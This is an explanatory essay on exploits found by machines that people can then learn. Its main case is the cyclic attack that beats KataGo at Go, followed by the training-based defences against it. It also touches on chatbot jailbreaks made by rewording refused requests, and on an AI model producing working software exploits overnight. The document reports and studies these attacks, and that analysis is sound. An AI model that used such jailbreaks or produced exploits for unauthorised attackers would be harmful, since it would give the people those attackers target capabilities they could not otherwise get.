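# Machine-discovered exploits that ordinary people can learn to use

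## What does it mean for a machine-found exploit to become teachable?

A machine-discovered exploit is an attack that a computer program found before any person did. The program may play one opponent repeatedly until it finds a weakness, feed random files to software until the software crashes, or read source code and test one guess after another. Researchers have used such searches against chatbots, programs that play the board game Go, and widely used operating systems and browsers.

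A machine-found exploit is teachable if a person can carry it out after an explanation, without the program and without repeating its search. Other exploits remain usable only by the program that found them. The best-known teachable example comes from Go, where people learned a method that a program had found and used it to beat KataGo, which normally beats the best human players. Teachable exploits are harder to defend against because the difficult search only has to happen once, and then anyone willing to try the method can use it with little effort.

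### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could use against it. For example, some 8.3 million Hyundai and Kia vehicles in the United States lacked an immobilizer, the part that keeps an engine from starting without the right key. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen official definitions of *vulnerability*. Most of them use the word "weakness", and many cover weak procedures as well as faulty code.

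An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability. For some Hyundai and Kia cars, it was a theft trick that spread through TikTok. A notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft*, linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, uses the word only for software that uses a vulnerability. That definition is too narrow for attacks people carry out themselves, because a thief's trick and a Go player's plan both work without code.

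A patch changes a system to remove a flaw or block its use. Hyundai and Kia, for example, wrote a free software update that lets the car turn on only with the key in the ignition switch. Although no machine discovered the method this update blocks, the case is useful because outsiders could learn the method from a video, while owners had to go and get the fix.

A jailbreak is an exploit in which an input gets an AI model to do what its makers trained it to refuse. In the simplest version, a chatbot refuses a request, and the user rewords it and gets the answer. The usual worry, described in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, is that such prompts draw out harmful information. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's guide to attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classes the jailbreak among the attacks that a system's primary user conducts. The attacker can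 use the same text box as everyone else, without breaking into the system.

A threat model describes who might attack a system, with what skill, access and resources, and why. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explains the idea using a house as an example. The owner asks what is worth protecting, from whom, how likely an attempt is and how bad a loss would be. A burglar and a roommate call for different precautions because the roommate already has a key.

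The threat model in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) allowed the attacker to run a copy of the opposing Go program and see how it evaluates any position. The attacker could not read the program's internal numbers and had to win by legal moves. Every threat model also includes a guess about attackers' skill, and teaching people an exploit can make that guess wrong. A homeowner who plans for a few practised lockpickers has many more possible intruders to consider once a video shows the whole town how to open the door.

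### Four costs

An attack involves four steps that are easy to treat as one. Someone has to find the exploit, and someone has to explain it or put it into a form that others can use. Each new user then has to learn it and carry it out. These steps may require money, computing time or study, or carry a risk of getting caught.

Finding and explaining an exploit each happen once, but every user has to learn it and carry it out. Let *F* be the effort of finding the exploit, *E* of explaining it, *L* of learning it and *C* of carrying it out. If *n* people use the exploit, the average effort per person is (*F* + *E*)/*n* + *L* + *C*. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero. A newcomer who had no part in the discovery needs only *L* + *C*, however large *F* was. Defenders who dismiss an attack because it takes too much effort are usually judging it by *F*.

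Finding an exploit can take far longer than teaching it. A four-digit padlock has 10,000 possible combinations, so a thief who spends five seconds on each needs nearly 14 hours to try them all, but can tell someone else the right one in a few seconds.

Machine search tends to widen the gap between the effort of finding an exploit and the effort of learning it, partly because it works by volume. Wang and colleagues spent about 2,223 days of graphics-processor time, or some six years on a single chip, training the program that found the main weakness in KataGo. That was about 14% of the computing that went into the KataGo network under attack. Software shows the same pattern at a lower price. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in the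 operating system OpenBSD. A thousand runs cost just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, which had been in the code for 27 years, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. The other runs produced several dozen further findings, but most of the extra money was spent because nobody knew where to look, and a person who is told about the flaw avoids that expense.

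When many people have tested a system, most of the flaws that are easy to find are gone. Wang and colleagues point out that a Go program that trains against itself will already have met the exploits that are simple to discover and learned to resist them. Carlini and colleagues make the same observation about heavily audited software. The flaws that remain tend to be hard to find, but they may still be easy to use. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and studied with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before their program did.

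A machine-found exploit may still be hard to explain, learn or carry out, so this has to be checked case by case. A search may end in a pattern that no one can put into words, which makes *E* very high, or in a procedure that requires a machine's precision, which makes *C* very high. Turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack may also take skilled work, and that work is part of *F*.

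### Taught, copied, delegated

An exploit can reach a new user in three ways. It is taught when the person learns the method, copied when the person reuses text or code, and delegated when the person hands the task to a tool. In Go, one of the researchers learned the attack by studying records of the attacking program's games, and then played it unaided. A chatbot user who pastes in a stranger's jailbreak has copied an exploit. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training delegated the work when they asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight. Carlini and colleagues report that the engineers had a complete working exploit the next morning.

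Of the three worries, copying is the oldest in computer security. *Strong Cryptography Can't Protect a Weak System* (Coffee, 1998) reported a talk in which the security writer Bruce Schneier said that an exotic attack is difficult only for the first person who uses it. Everyone after that runs the first person's script, just as a teenager can fire a pistol without knowing any ballistics. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) later made the same point using locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and opening one doesn't guarantee that you can open the next. But if someone finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks and publishes software that exploits it, anyone can open every door.

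The routes differ first in how much skill they require. Teaching requires a pupil with enough background to follow the lesson, and the researcher who learned the Go attack from game records was an expert player. Copying requires almost no skill. Delegation requires users to describe what they want and have access to a capable tool. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) acknowledges that AI systems attack more effectively when trained people use them, though the systems need less and less prompting to act alone. The essay also raises the concern that long professional training passes on a code of conduct, which people who acquire the ability without the training don't receive.

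How fast an exploit spreads depends on how much skill it takes to use. A copied exploit spreads as fast as people can send it, and each recipient can use it immediately. A taught exploit spreads only as fast as people can study and practise it. The spread of a delegated exploit is limited by the tool's price, who has access to it and how many hours it needs to run.

Understanding a method matters most when the maker alters the system or the attacker moves on to another target, because a person who understands the method can adjust it. Wang and colleagues tested their attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, on two other strong Go programs. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People who understood the idea have since used it to beat both programs, so in this case the explanation transferred better than the attacking program did.

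Copied exploits are more brittle, and their users may not get full value from them even while they work. *Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) traced reported break-ins through three software flaws of the late 1990s. One of the flaws, in a program that came with popular web servers, let an intruder run any command on the machine. The first known script for it only fetched the password file. Most of the reported break-ins went no further, although the intruders could have done far more. The paper took this as support for the belief that many of them ran the script blindly. When a patch arrives, people who use scripts this way can do little except wait for someone else to write a new one.

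Arbaugh and his co-authors put scripts and written "cookbooks" into a single stage of a flaw's life because both let people with little or no skill attack. This grouping is reasonable for counting attackers, but it hides a difference that matters for predicting what happens after a fix, since people who read a good cookbook may learn to devise attacks themselves.

A user who delegates an exploit to an AI agent can adapt only as well as the agent does, but the agent may adapt very well. When it meets an obstacle, it can try another approach without the user understanding any of it. Delegation also makes explaining an exploit closer to handing it over, because anyone with an agent can use a technical description that was once useful only to skilled readers. According to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, a research team used AI to quickly reproduce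 hundreds of known vulnerabilities from public information.

### How many people, and how soon

Whether a teachable exploit is a serious danger depends on how many people gain the ability to attack, and how soon they gain it compared with when the fix is in place.

A reader commenting on the 2026 essay on skill and ability objected that the number of new attackers matters less than it seems if they all use the same ready-made tool, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is right wherever the defence is installed, but if some machines still lack it, a larger number of attackers will find them sooner. The objection also applies less to attackers who can adapt, either because they understand the method or because their tool can vary it.

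Counting the people who have learned to use an exploit is difficult, and most available figures count attacks instead. For example, *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, from IIHS, a research body funded by American insurers, reports that theft claims for the two makes were more than 11 times as high in late 2023 as in early 2020. *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), from its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, attributes the rise partly to instructional videos. The claims cannot show how many people learned the trick or how many thefts each of them committed.

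The timing of a fix also needs care, because owners may install it long after the maker releases it. Hyundai and Kia began their update in February 2023. AP's *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates* reports that by December, 30% of the eligible Hyundais and 28% of the eligible Kias in the insurers' database had it. Theft claims were 53% less frequent among those cars than among cars without the update, so the patch helped, but claims for the two makes as a whole kept rising through 2023.

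Software owners are often slow to install updates too, sometimes for good reason. Large organisations test an update first, since a bad one can break the systems they depend on. In the web-server case that Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh studied, break-ins began to climb steeply only six months after a correction was available, and they continued for more than two years after that. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change the model for every user at once, without waiting for them to install an update.

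In the 1990s defenders had those six months. The time attackers need has since become much shorter. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 finding by Ablon and Bogart that specialists took about three weeks, on average, to turn a flaw into a working exploit. In 2026 Anthropic's model did this for a known Linux flaw in under a day, for less than $2,000, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. That is a single case rather than an average, but many organisations need more than a day to test a patch.

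## What happened when people learned an attack that a program had found on Go AIs?

A reader who knows a little Go can use game records and forum posts to follow the attack on KataGo from the program that found it to the amateurs who learned it.

### The game and its ranks

Go is more than 2,500 years old, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an enemy group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The result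 often depends on whether a large group survives, and good players can judge this many moves ahead.

Amateur ranks start at about 30 kyu for a beginner and count down to 1 kyu. The dan grades above that count upwards and stop at 9 dan on KGS, an online Go server. A 17 kyu player is a novice, and a 5 kyu player is a solid club player. The weaker player may start with extra stones on the board to even up a game, roughly one for each rank of difference. A professional given nine of these handicap stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

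Programs overtook people at Go in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account by members of the team that attacked KataGo. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then plays out possible continuations. The number of positions it examines before each move, known as visits, largely determines how well it plays.

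Wang and colleagues estimated that the version they attacked played like a weak professional without any search and surpassed the best humans at around 128 visits, a measure of how much it searches per move. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 rating points above the world's top player, which means it should win about 97% of games between them. These estimates are rough because they combine results from several programs, but the team's main tests used at least 4,096 visits, far more than the estimated number needed to surpass the best humans.

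### Training for a single opponent

Strong Go programs usually learn by playing against copies of themselves, so both sides improve together. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversarial policy, a program whose only purpose is to beat one particular opponent, against a frozen copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses. An ordinary Go program predicts its opponent's replies by working out what it would play itself. The attacking program took those predictions from the KataGo copy, so it could choose a bad move whenever KataGo was likely to answer with a worse one. It needed only the copy's output to do this.

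An untrained attacker would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn very little, so the researchers started with an early, weak version that played without search. They brought in a stronger version each time the attacker won more than half its games. Once the attacker could beat the newest version, they kept doubling that version's search visits, up to 131,072.

Training the attacking program took about a million games, fewer than 2% of the number used to train KataGo. It still needed about 14% as much computing, because games against an opponent that searches deeply are slow to produce. Much of that computing brought only a small improvement, since a version trained for just over half as long already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

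The team's method had first found a different exploit, using only about 20 days of processor time. The attacker passed its turn while far behind by human standards, and KataGo passed in reply, which ended the game. The attacker then won under the strict scoring rules that computers use. Some Go players objected that this was a quirk of the rules, although KataGo had trained under those same rules.

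Accounts differ on whether a person could use this earlier exploit. *Champion Model Is No Go*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a novice tried the program's strategy against KataGo and could not win. The first post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*, a thread on the Online Go Server (OGS) forum, credits the researchers with showing how a player could use the exploit.

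Wang and colleagues then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new attacker against the modified program. This training produced the cyclic attack, which also works on the unmodified KataGo.

The finished attacker, using 600 visits a move, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It won 82% against KataGo at one million visits and 72% at 10 million, though these two figures rest on 50 games each and either could be off by about a dozen points. At 10 million visits, KataGo examines far more positions than the attacker and needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, but it still lost most of its games.

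More search helps KataGo, but no practical amount is enough. The researchers took five positions in which KataGo, searching with a million visits, had missed its last chance to win. When they raised the search to a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker is a weak player against people. Anyone could play it on KGS for a month, and it earned a rank of about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. According to the page, the test was imperfect because the attacker was still predicting KataGo's replies while it played a person. The team doubts that better predictions would have prevented its losses, because it also does poorly against some versions of KataGo other than the one it trained to beat.

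### A ring that looks safe

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the cyclic attack works. The attacker forms a group of stones, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's stones. This leaves KataGo with a ring of stones that has enemy stones both inside and outside it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but never does, and it loses the game because the ring is captured.

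For most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The team's Go expert analysed one of these games in detail and thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving moves.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, who posts on Go forums as lightvector, has suggested that the network may miscount the liberties of a group that forms a ring. The network passes information from each point to its neighbours, one step at a time. This is a workable way to add up the liberties of a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the information can travel all the way round. The network may then count the same liberties more than once and overestimate how safe the group is.

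Wu tested the idea by editing positions. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread that RobertJasiek started on the forum Life in 19x19, Wu reported that the large error appeared when a connection closed the ring, but not when a group was merely surrounded. Wu also said the explanation was unproven, and some evidence suggests it should not be tied too closely to one type of network. The project's page *Vision transformer* describes a Go program that the researchers built on a different type of network, and the original attack still works on it.

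The search took time to produce an attack that people could learn. The team's expert looked at games from different stages of training. Early on, the attacker was beating a weak version of KataGo, but the expert could find no consistent, understandable plan in its play. Later it began attacking large groups that were short of liberties, only some of which were rings. About halfway through training, it settled on attacking rings. Towards the end, it learned to set its trap more moves in advance, so that a deeper search would miss it too.

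### Pelrine plays without the program

Many observers did not expect a person to be able to copy the attack. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says its writer was wrong to assume that anything able to beat KataGo must be a strong all-round player and that no human could repeat its feats.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the program's game records. On the KGS server, Pelrine first played JBXKata005, a 9-dan bot that someone outside the team had built on KataGo. It was the strongest bot available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. Even in the loss, the attack captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win, according to *Human games*.

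Pelrine then gave the same bot handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won each time. A nine-stone handicap would normally decide the game. It made little difference here, probably because the attack depends on one capture, which can be worth more than the whole head start. The extra stones made the inside group slightly harder to set up, since the bot had that part of the board surrounded from the first move.

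Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Even top professionals normally can't win at those settings, so Pelrine would almost certainly have lost without learning the attack. KataGo used a new network that Wu had trained for a tournament, which should have been at least as strong as the version the attacking program had trained against. Pelrine has since learned a later variant of the attack, also by studying a program's games, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it too beat KataGo.

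### Why the lesson travelled better than the program

The attacking program had won only 6.1% of its 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of its 142 games against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero.

This comparison is somewhat tilted in Pelrine's favor, because the program faced Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits a move, while Leela Zero had 4,096 in Pelrine's nine games. Nine games is also a very small sample, and the result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Even 30% is well above 6.1%, though, and Pelrine's win at 100,000 visits shows that the method can work against Leela Zero at a deeper setting than the program faced.

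One reason for the gap is that the program kept predicting KataGo's moves even when it was playing Leela Zero, so its predictions were repeatedly wrong. It had also learned which moves KataGo tends to play. In the Life in 19x19 thread, Wu explained that the programs misjudge rings in the same way but prefer different moves along the way, so the moves that lead one program into trouble may not work on another.

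An experienced player who had watched both the program and the people who copied it made a similar point in an online discussion. The program seemed to have memorised particular sequences. After reaching a winning position, it often blundered several times, apparently because KataGo had never punished those mistakes in training. People played more cautiously and, once they were winning, usually closed off the opponent's ways out, including ones the opponent showed no sign of noticing.

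Understanding may not explain all of this. Pelrine knew the idea behind the attack but was also a far better Go player than the 17-kyu program, and players need general skill when an opponent does something unexpected. The researchers did not separate the effects of understanding and skill. Doing so would require players of similar rank, some who had learned the idea and others who had only memorised sequences, to play against a program that none of them had practised on.

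The comparison shows that a failed transfer test can mislead people assessing a new exploit. People went on to use the cyclic attack against several other Go programs, including Fine Art, which belongs to the Chinese company Tencent. Someone who knew only the attacking program's results might have thought those programs were at little risk. The human attackers could learn the method on a program that anyone can download, so they did not need a copy of the target to train on.

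### From the paper to the forums

Wang and colleagues published their first draft, which described the passing exploit, in November 2022. According to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the community site MetaFilter, some people in the Go world dismissed it. The OGS thread points to a discussion on KataGo's development site that began on 27 November and grew partly out of people's attempts to imitate the program. Another discussion began there on 16 December. Some early attempts may have involved passing rather than rings.

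A revised paper introduced the cyclic attack, and players in the OGS thread worked out how to use it. One poster reduced the idea to a few diagrams, and another asked whether it was really that easy. Someone replied that getting KataGo to build a large ring was a separate problem. One player got a KataGo bot to give up a big group but still lost, because the rest of the board was worth more. Then a player wrote "I did it!" and posted a win against a KataGo bot limited to 50 playouts, a measure of search similar to visits.

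This was apparently the game that another user mentioned in the Life in 19x19 thread, which followed press coverage in February 2023. That user said a 5-kyu player on OGS had reported a successful attempt two months earlier. That was around December 2022, only about a month after the paper's first draft.

Some forum claims are weak evidence. A poster in the OGS thread, who said they were under ten years old, reported beating KataGo on a 9×9 board. The attacking program formed its rings only on boards of 12×12 or larger, so this win, if it happened, probably involved a different method.

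A Financial Times story brought Pelrine's games to a wider public in February 2023, and other outlets repeated it. Posters in the OGS thread then described people using the strategy on a large Chinese server, apparently Fox, and beating the bots on the training site AI Sensei. Around the same time, a player on the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have repeated the win with a nine-stone handicap against several versions of KataGo.

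By 17 April, when the MetaFilter post appeared, Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher on YouTube, had also made a video lesson demonstrating the attack against one of the strongest programs. In July Gleave and colleagues linked to games in which other players had beaten Sai and Fine Art, and to a video teaching the method. Wang and colleagues also list human wins against ELF OpenGo, and *Vision transformer* reports that cyclic attacks work on Golaxy too. These lists don't give the ranks of the people who beat the programs.

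The programs that people beat were not equally strong, and the number of visits matters as much as the name of the program.

| Player | Program and setting | Normal strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelrine | JBXKata005, even games | 9 dan, the top bot on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| Pelrine | JBXKata005 with three, five and nine handicap stones | The same bot with a head start | Won every game |
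| Pelrine | KataGo, 100,000 visits | Far above the best humans | Won |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Far above the best humans | Won |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Weaker than at 100,000 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| OGS player, reportedly 5 kyu | KataGo bot, 50 playouts | Probably a strong professional | One win reported |

The first amateur success came within weeks, and a popular teacher was giving lessons within about five months. That is quick for a method that takes study and practice, especially when there was little to gain from it. The worst outcome that posters in the OGS thread foresaw was distorted ratings, as players beat strong bots and gained ranks they had not earned. The forum posts do not show how many people learned the attack. They record successes far better than failures, since a player who tried it and lost had little reason to post.

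### How ordinary were the people?

News reports correctly called Pelrine an amateur, but in Go the word covers everyone who is not a professional, from beginners to people who have studied for decades. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*, following the Financial Times, placed Pelrine one level below the top amateur rank. Sibicky, the YouTube teacher, is also a strong amateur, so neither case shows what an average player could do.

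In the Financial Times text that Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* (2023) reproduced, Pelrine said the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn and that an intermediate player could use it to beat the machines. The MetaFilter post likewise suggested that anyone with a basic understanding of the game should be able to follow Sibicky's lesson. But following a lesson is easier than winning with the method, and experts can forget how much a method relies on their own background.

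The best evidence for Pelrine's view is the 5-kyu report, which covers a single game. The bot had 50 playouts a move, about one two-thousandth of the search KataGo had when Pelrine beat it. But Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo would rank among the world's top 500 players with only eight playouts. If the bot used a comparable network, a club player beat an opponent of professional strength, which would be next to impossible by ordinary play. The game shows that a player of this level could use the attack at least once, but not how often it would work or whether it would have worked against a deeper search.

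The experienced player who compared people with the program thought most people used the exploit much less reliably, because they had not practised ways of keeping a particular bot from accidentally disrupting the plan. They improved as they went on. They still had to count liberties correctly, keep enough territory elsewhere and recognise when the ring could no longer escape. Someone who had never played Go would need to learn the game first.

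Before the attack was found, even the best players almost never beat these programs. Afterwards, a strong amateur could beat them almost whenever they tried, and a club player did it at least once against a weaker setting. "Ordinary people" is therefore a fair description only if it means people without professional talent or a computer's help during the game. How much practice a typical club player would need to win regularly is unknown, because the evidence comes from one expert's test games and from players who chose to report their results.

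### How much did the machine discover?

People knew about the weakness before the attacking program existed. In the Life in 19x19 thread, Wu recalled that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably a third program, MiniGo, all made the same misjudgment when he tested them after the weakness with ring-shaped groups "was first found, in like 2020 or 2021". Wu was writing from memory and was unsure of the date, but a commenter under *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* also wrote that people had known Go programs handled such groups badly, though nobody had been sure there was a consistent way to exploit it.

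The team credits a human-made board position with inspiring the project. Michael Dennis, one of the researchers, had composed it to trick KataGo. The researchers also decided to block the passing exploit and search again, and without that decision the program might never have found the rings.

People had already found the vulnerability, a tendency to misjudge rings, but the program found the exploit, a way to make KataGo build a vulnerable ring in game after game and to capture it before the search detected the danger. Wu's recollection therefore does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who knew of nobody exploiting the weakness earlier. The cyclic attack can accurately be called "machine-discovered" as long as the term refers to the method of winning.

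People might eventually have found the method on their own, and at least one participant in the online discussions thought they could have, but they had little reason to look for it. Wu estimated that large rings in any danger appear in fewer than one in a thousand normal games, so a program that misjudged them would hardly ever lose because of it. KataGo's team began adding such positions to its training only in mid-December 2022, after the attacking program had shown that an opponent could create them deliberately.

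## Does fixing the flaw end the attack?

Wang and colleagues could stop KataGo from passing too early with a simple rule, because passing is a single move that a program can recognise. The rule did not change how KataGo judges groups of stones, so it gave no protection against the cyclic attack.

Fixing an instance blocks one known attack, while fixing a class removes the weakness that makes that attack and its variants possible. The passing rule fixed only an instance, and the tendency that the attack exploited remained. When members of the same team later trained new attackers against versions of KataGo that searched very little, they kept the rule on so that the attackers would not learn the passing trick again.

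Rings are harder to forbid because they vary in size, shape and position and are often harmless. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against them in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained a new attacker against each defended program, since a real attacker would also adapt.

### Training on known positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began the first defence in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of the games that KataGo played against itself from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, so that it would learn how games with endangered rings end. Players online found other kinds of ring, which were also added to the training, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

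This worked against the original attacker. A network from May 2023 beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. After further training against that network, the attacker won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

By December 2023 KataGo had received more than three times as much of this training, and the original attacker never beat it. But after further training, the attacker won 92% of its games. It won less often when KataGo searched more deeply. One version of the attacker won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

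The team told Wu, who added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training data in February 2024. The attacker that had won 65% of its games won only 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built larger, longer rings and won 56% of its games against that network at 65,536 visits. They started from an attacker trained in 2023, and the further training took 293 days of graphics-processor time, compared with about 41,500 for the KataGo network. They stopped while the attacker was still improving.

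They also found a weakness unrelated to rings by starting from an early attacker that had not yet learned to use them. In what *Positional adversarial training* calls the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that should have died survives. This attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, although that network is stronger than the best humans at about 64 visits.

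Wu checked older networks and found they misjudged such positions too, so the training on rings had probably not caused the problem. After KataGo trained on examples of the gift attack, the attacker lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network. The team did not train a new gift attacker against that network, so the result shows only that the known version stopped working.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

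Hand-written positions cover only the attacks someone has already noticed. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill.

Each new defender learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could usually beat all the earlier attackers too. It rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers were weak players. The ninth attacker, trained against the final defender, then won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

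That attacker had trained through every earlier round, which few outsiders could replicate. The team therefore trained another attacker without using the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits, and its training took less than 5% of the computing used for the defence. This attacker also captured rings, but it built them differently, using connections between stones that are normally secure. When it threatened to cut one of these connections, the defender protected the connection and lost the whole ring, although it could have saved the ring by capturing nearby stones.

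Learning to resist a known attack took much less computing than finding one. The nine rounds of defence took 282 processor-days in total, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114. A developer who wants to train against future attacks has to do the larger job of finding them first. The defence training also made the program somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games when both searched 4,096 positions a move.

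### A different kind of network

The third defence tested whether KataGo's type of network causes the weakness. The team trained a Go program that uses a transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker had never played this program but still won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. *Vision transformer* reports that a version of the attacker with further training won 78% at 65,536 visits.

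In a smaller test, the researchers set up a position on an 11×11 board that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone, which broke the ring, the program correctly put White's chance at 1.7%. Increasing the search to 2,048 visits corrected the program's estimate for the original position.

The older type of network therefore cannot be the only cause. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a bad judgment that both sides share. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would withstand the attack. Theirs was small and was trained for 563 processor-days without the special positions used for KataGo. The experiment also did not combine the new design with the training on rings that had helped KataGo.

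### One idea, many shapes

Tseng and colleagues say the defense against the cyclic attack is easy to explain to novices. The defender should capture the attacker's stones inside the ring, which have few liberties and cannot escape, before the attacker captures the ring. They estimate that an amateur would make the right decision almost every time. They did not test this with novices, but it fits the two games in which Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat the original attacker.

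The advice works for a ring of any size, anywhere on the board, but KataGo never receives advice of this kind. Training adjusts its network until the network's estimates match the results of the games it has played. The network can match them using patterns that work for the rings in those games but fail for a larger ring or one in another place. A pupil who has memorised the times tables up to 12 without learning how to multiply has a similar problem with 13 × 14.

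The attackers from the nine rounds differed mainly in where they built the ring and what they put inside it. A person would see these as versions of one trick, and anyone who could beat one attacker could almost certainly beat the others, but each version could be a new problem for KataGo.

Wu draws the same contrast in a March 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Ring-shaped groups can fool people at first, but they usually understand the idea after a few examples. A network needs examples of many combinations of liberties, surrounded spaces and neighbouring groups, and there are too many to cover them all.

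The defended programs did learn something that carried over to new attacks, so the contrast is one of degree. The final defender from the nine rounds had never met the attacker that used secure-looking connections, but at 4,096 visits it lost only 4% of their games. Its training and the deeper search together protected it against an unfamiliar ring.

### What the defences cost attackers

The table gives the results of newly trained attackers against each defended program. The last column compares the computing used to train the attacker, including the earlier attackers it was built from, with the computing used to train the program it played.

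| Defended program | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, cyclic attack | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, gift attack | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds, ninth attacker | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
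| Nine rounds, separate attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | 78% at 65,536 | 467%, or 73% for the extra training alone |

The undefended KataGo had lost 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, so the defences made the attacks less reliable. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, also says new attacks took more computing to find than the original. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network needed 3,671 processor-days, including those spent on its predecessors, compared with 2,223 for the first cyclic attacker.

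However, KataGo's own training had also grown over the same period. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original attacker used about 10% as much computing as the network it beat, and that the one that beat the May 2024 network used about 9%. (Wang and colleagues had put the first figure at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training.) The computing needed for an attack rose in absolute terms but barely changed relative to the computing used to train KataGo. Anyone who already has an earlier attacker can start from it, as the team did, and needs computing only for the extra training.

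The defences seem to have narrowed the range of attacks as well. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, probably because fewer alternatives still worked. An attack that depends on one exact shape is harder for a person to copy.

### Can people still carry it out?

Pelrine also studied the new attackers' games and tried to copy their attacks unaided. Pelrine beat the December 2023 network with the cyclic attack that depended on an exact shape, but only after more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against a bot running an undefended KataGo. The settings differed, but the gap suggests that the defence made this version of the attack much harder for a person.

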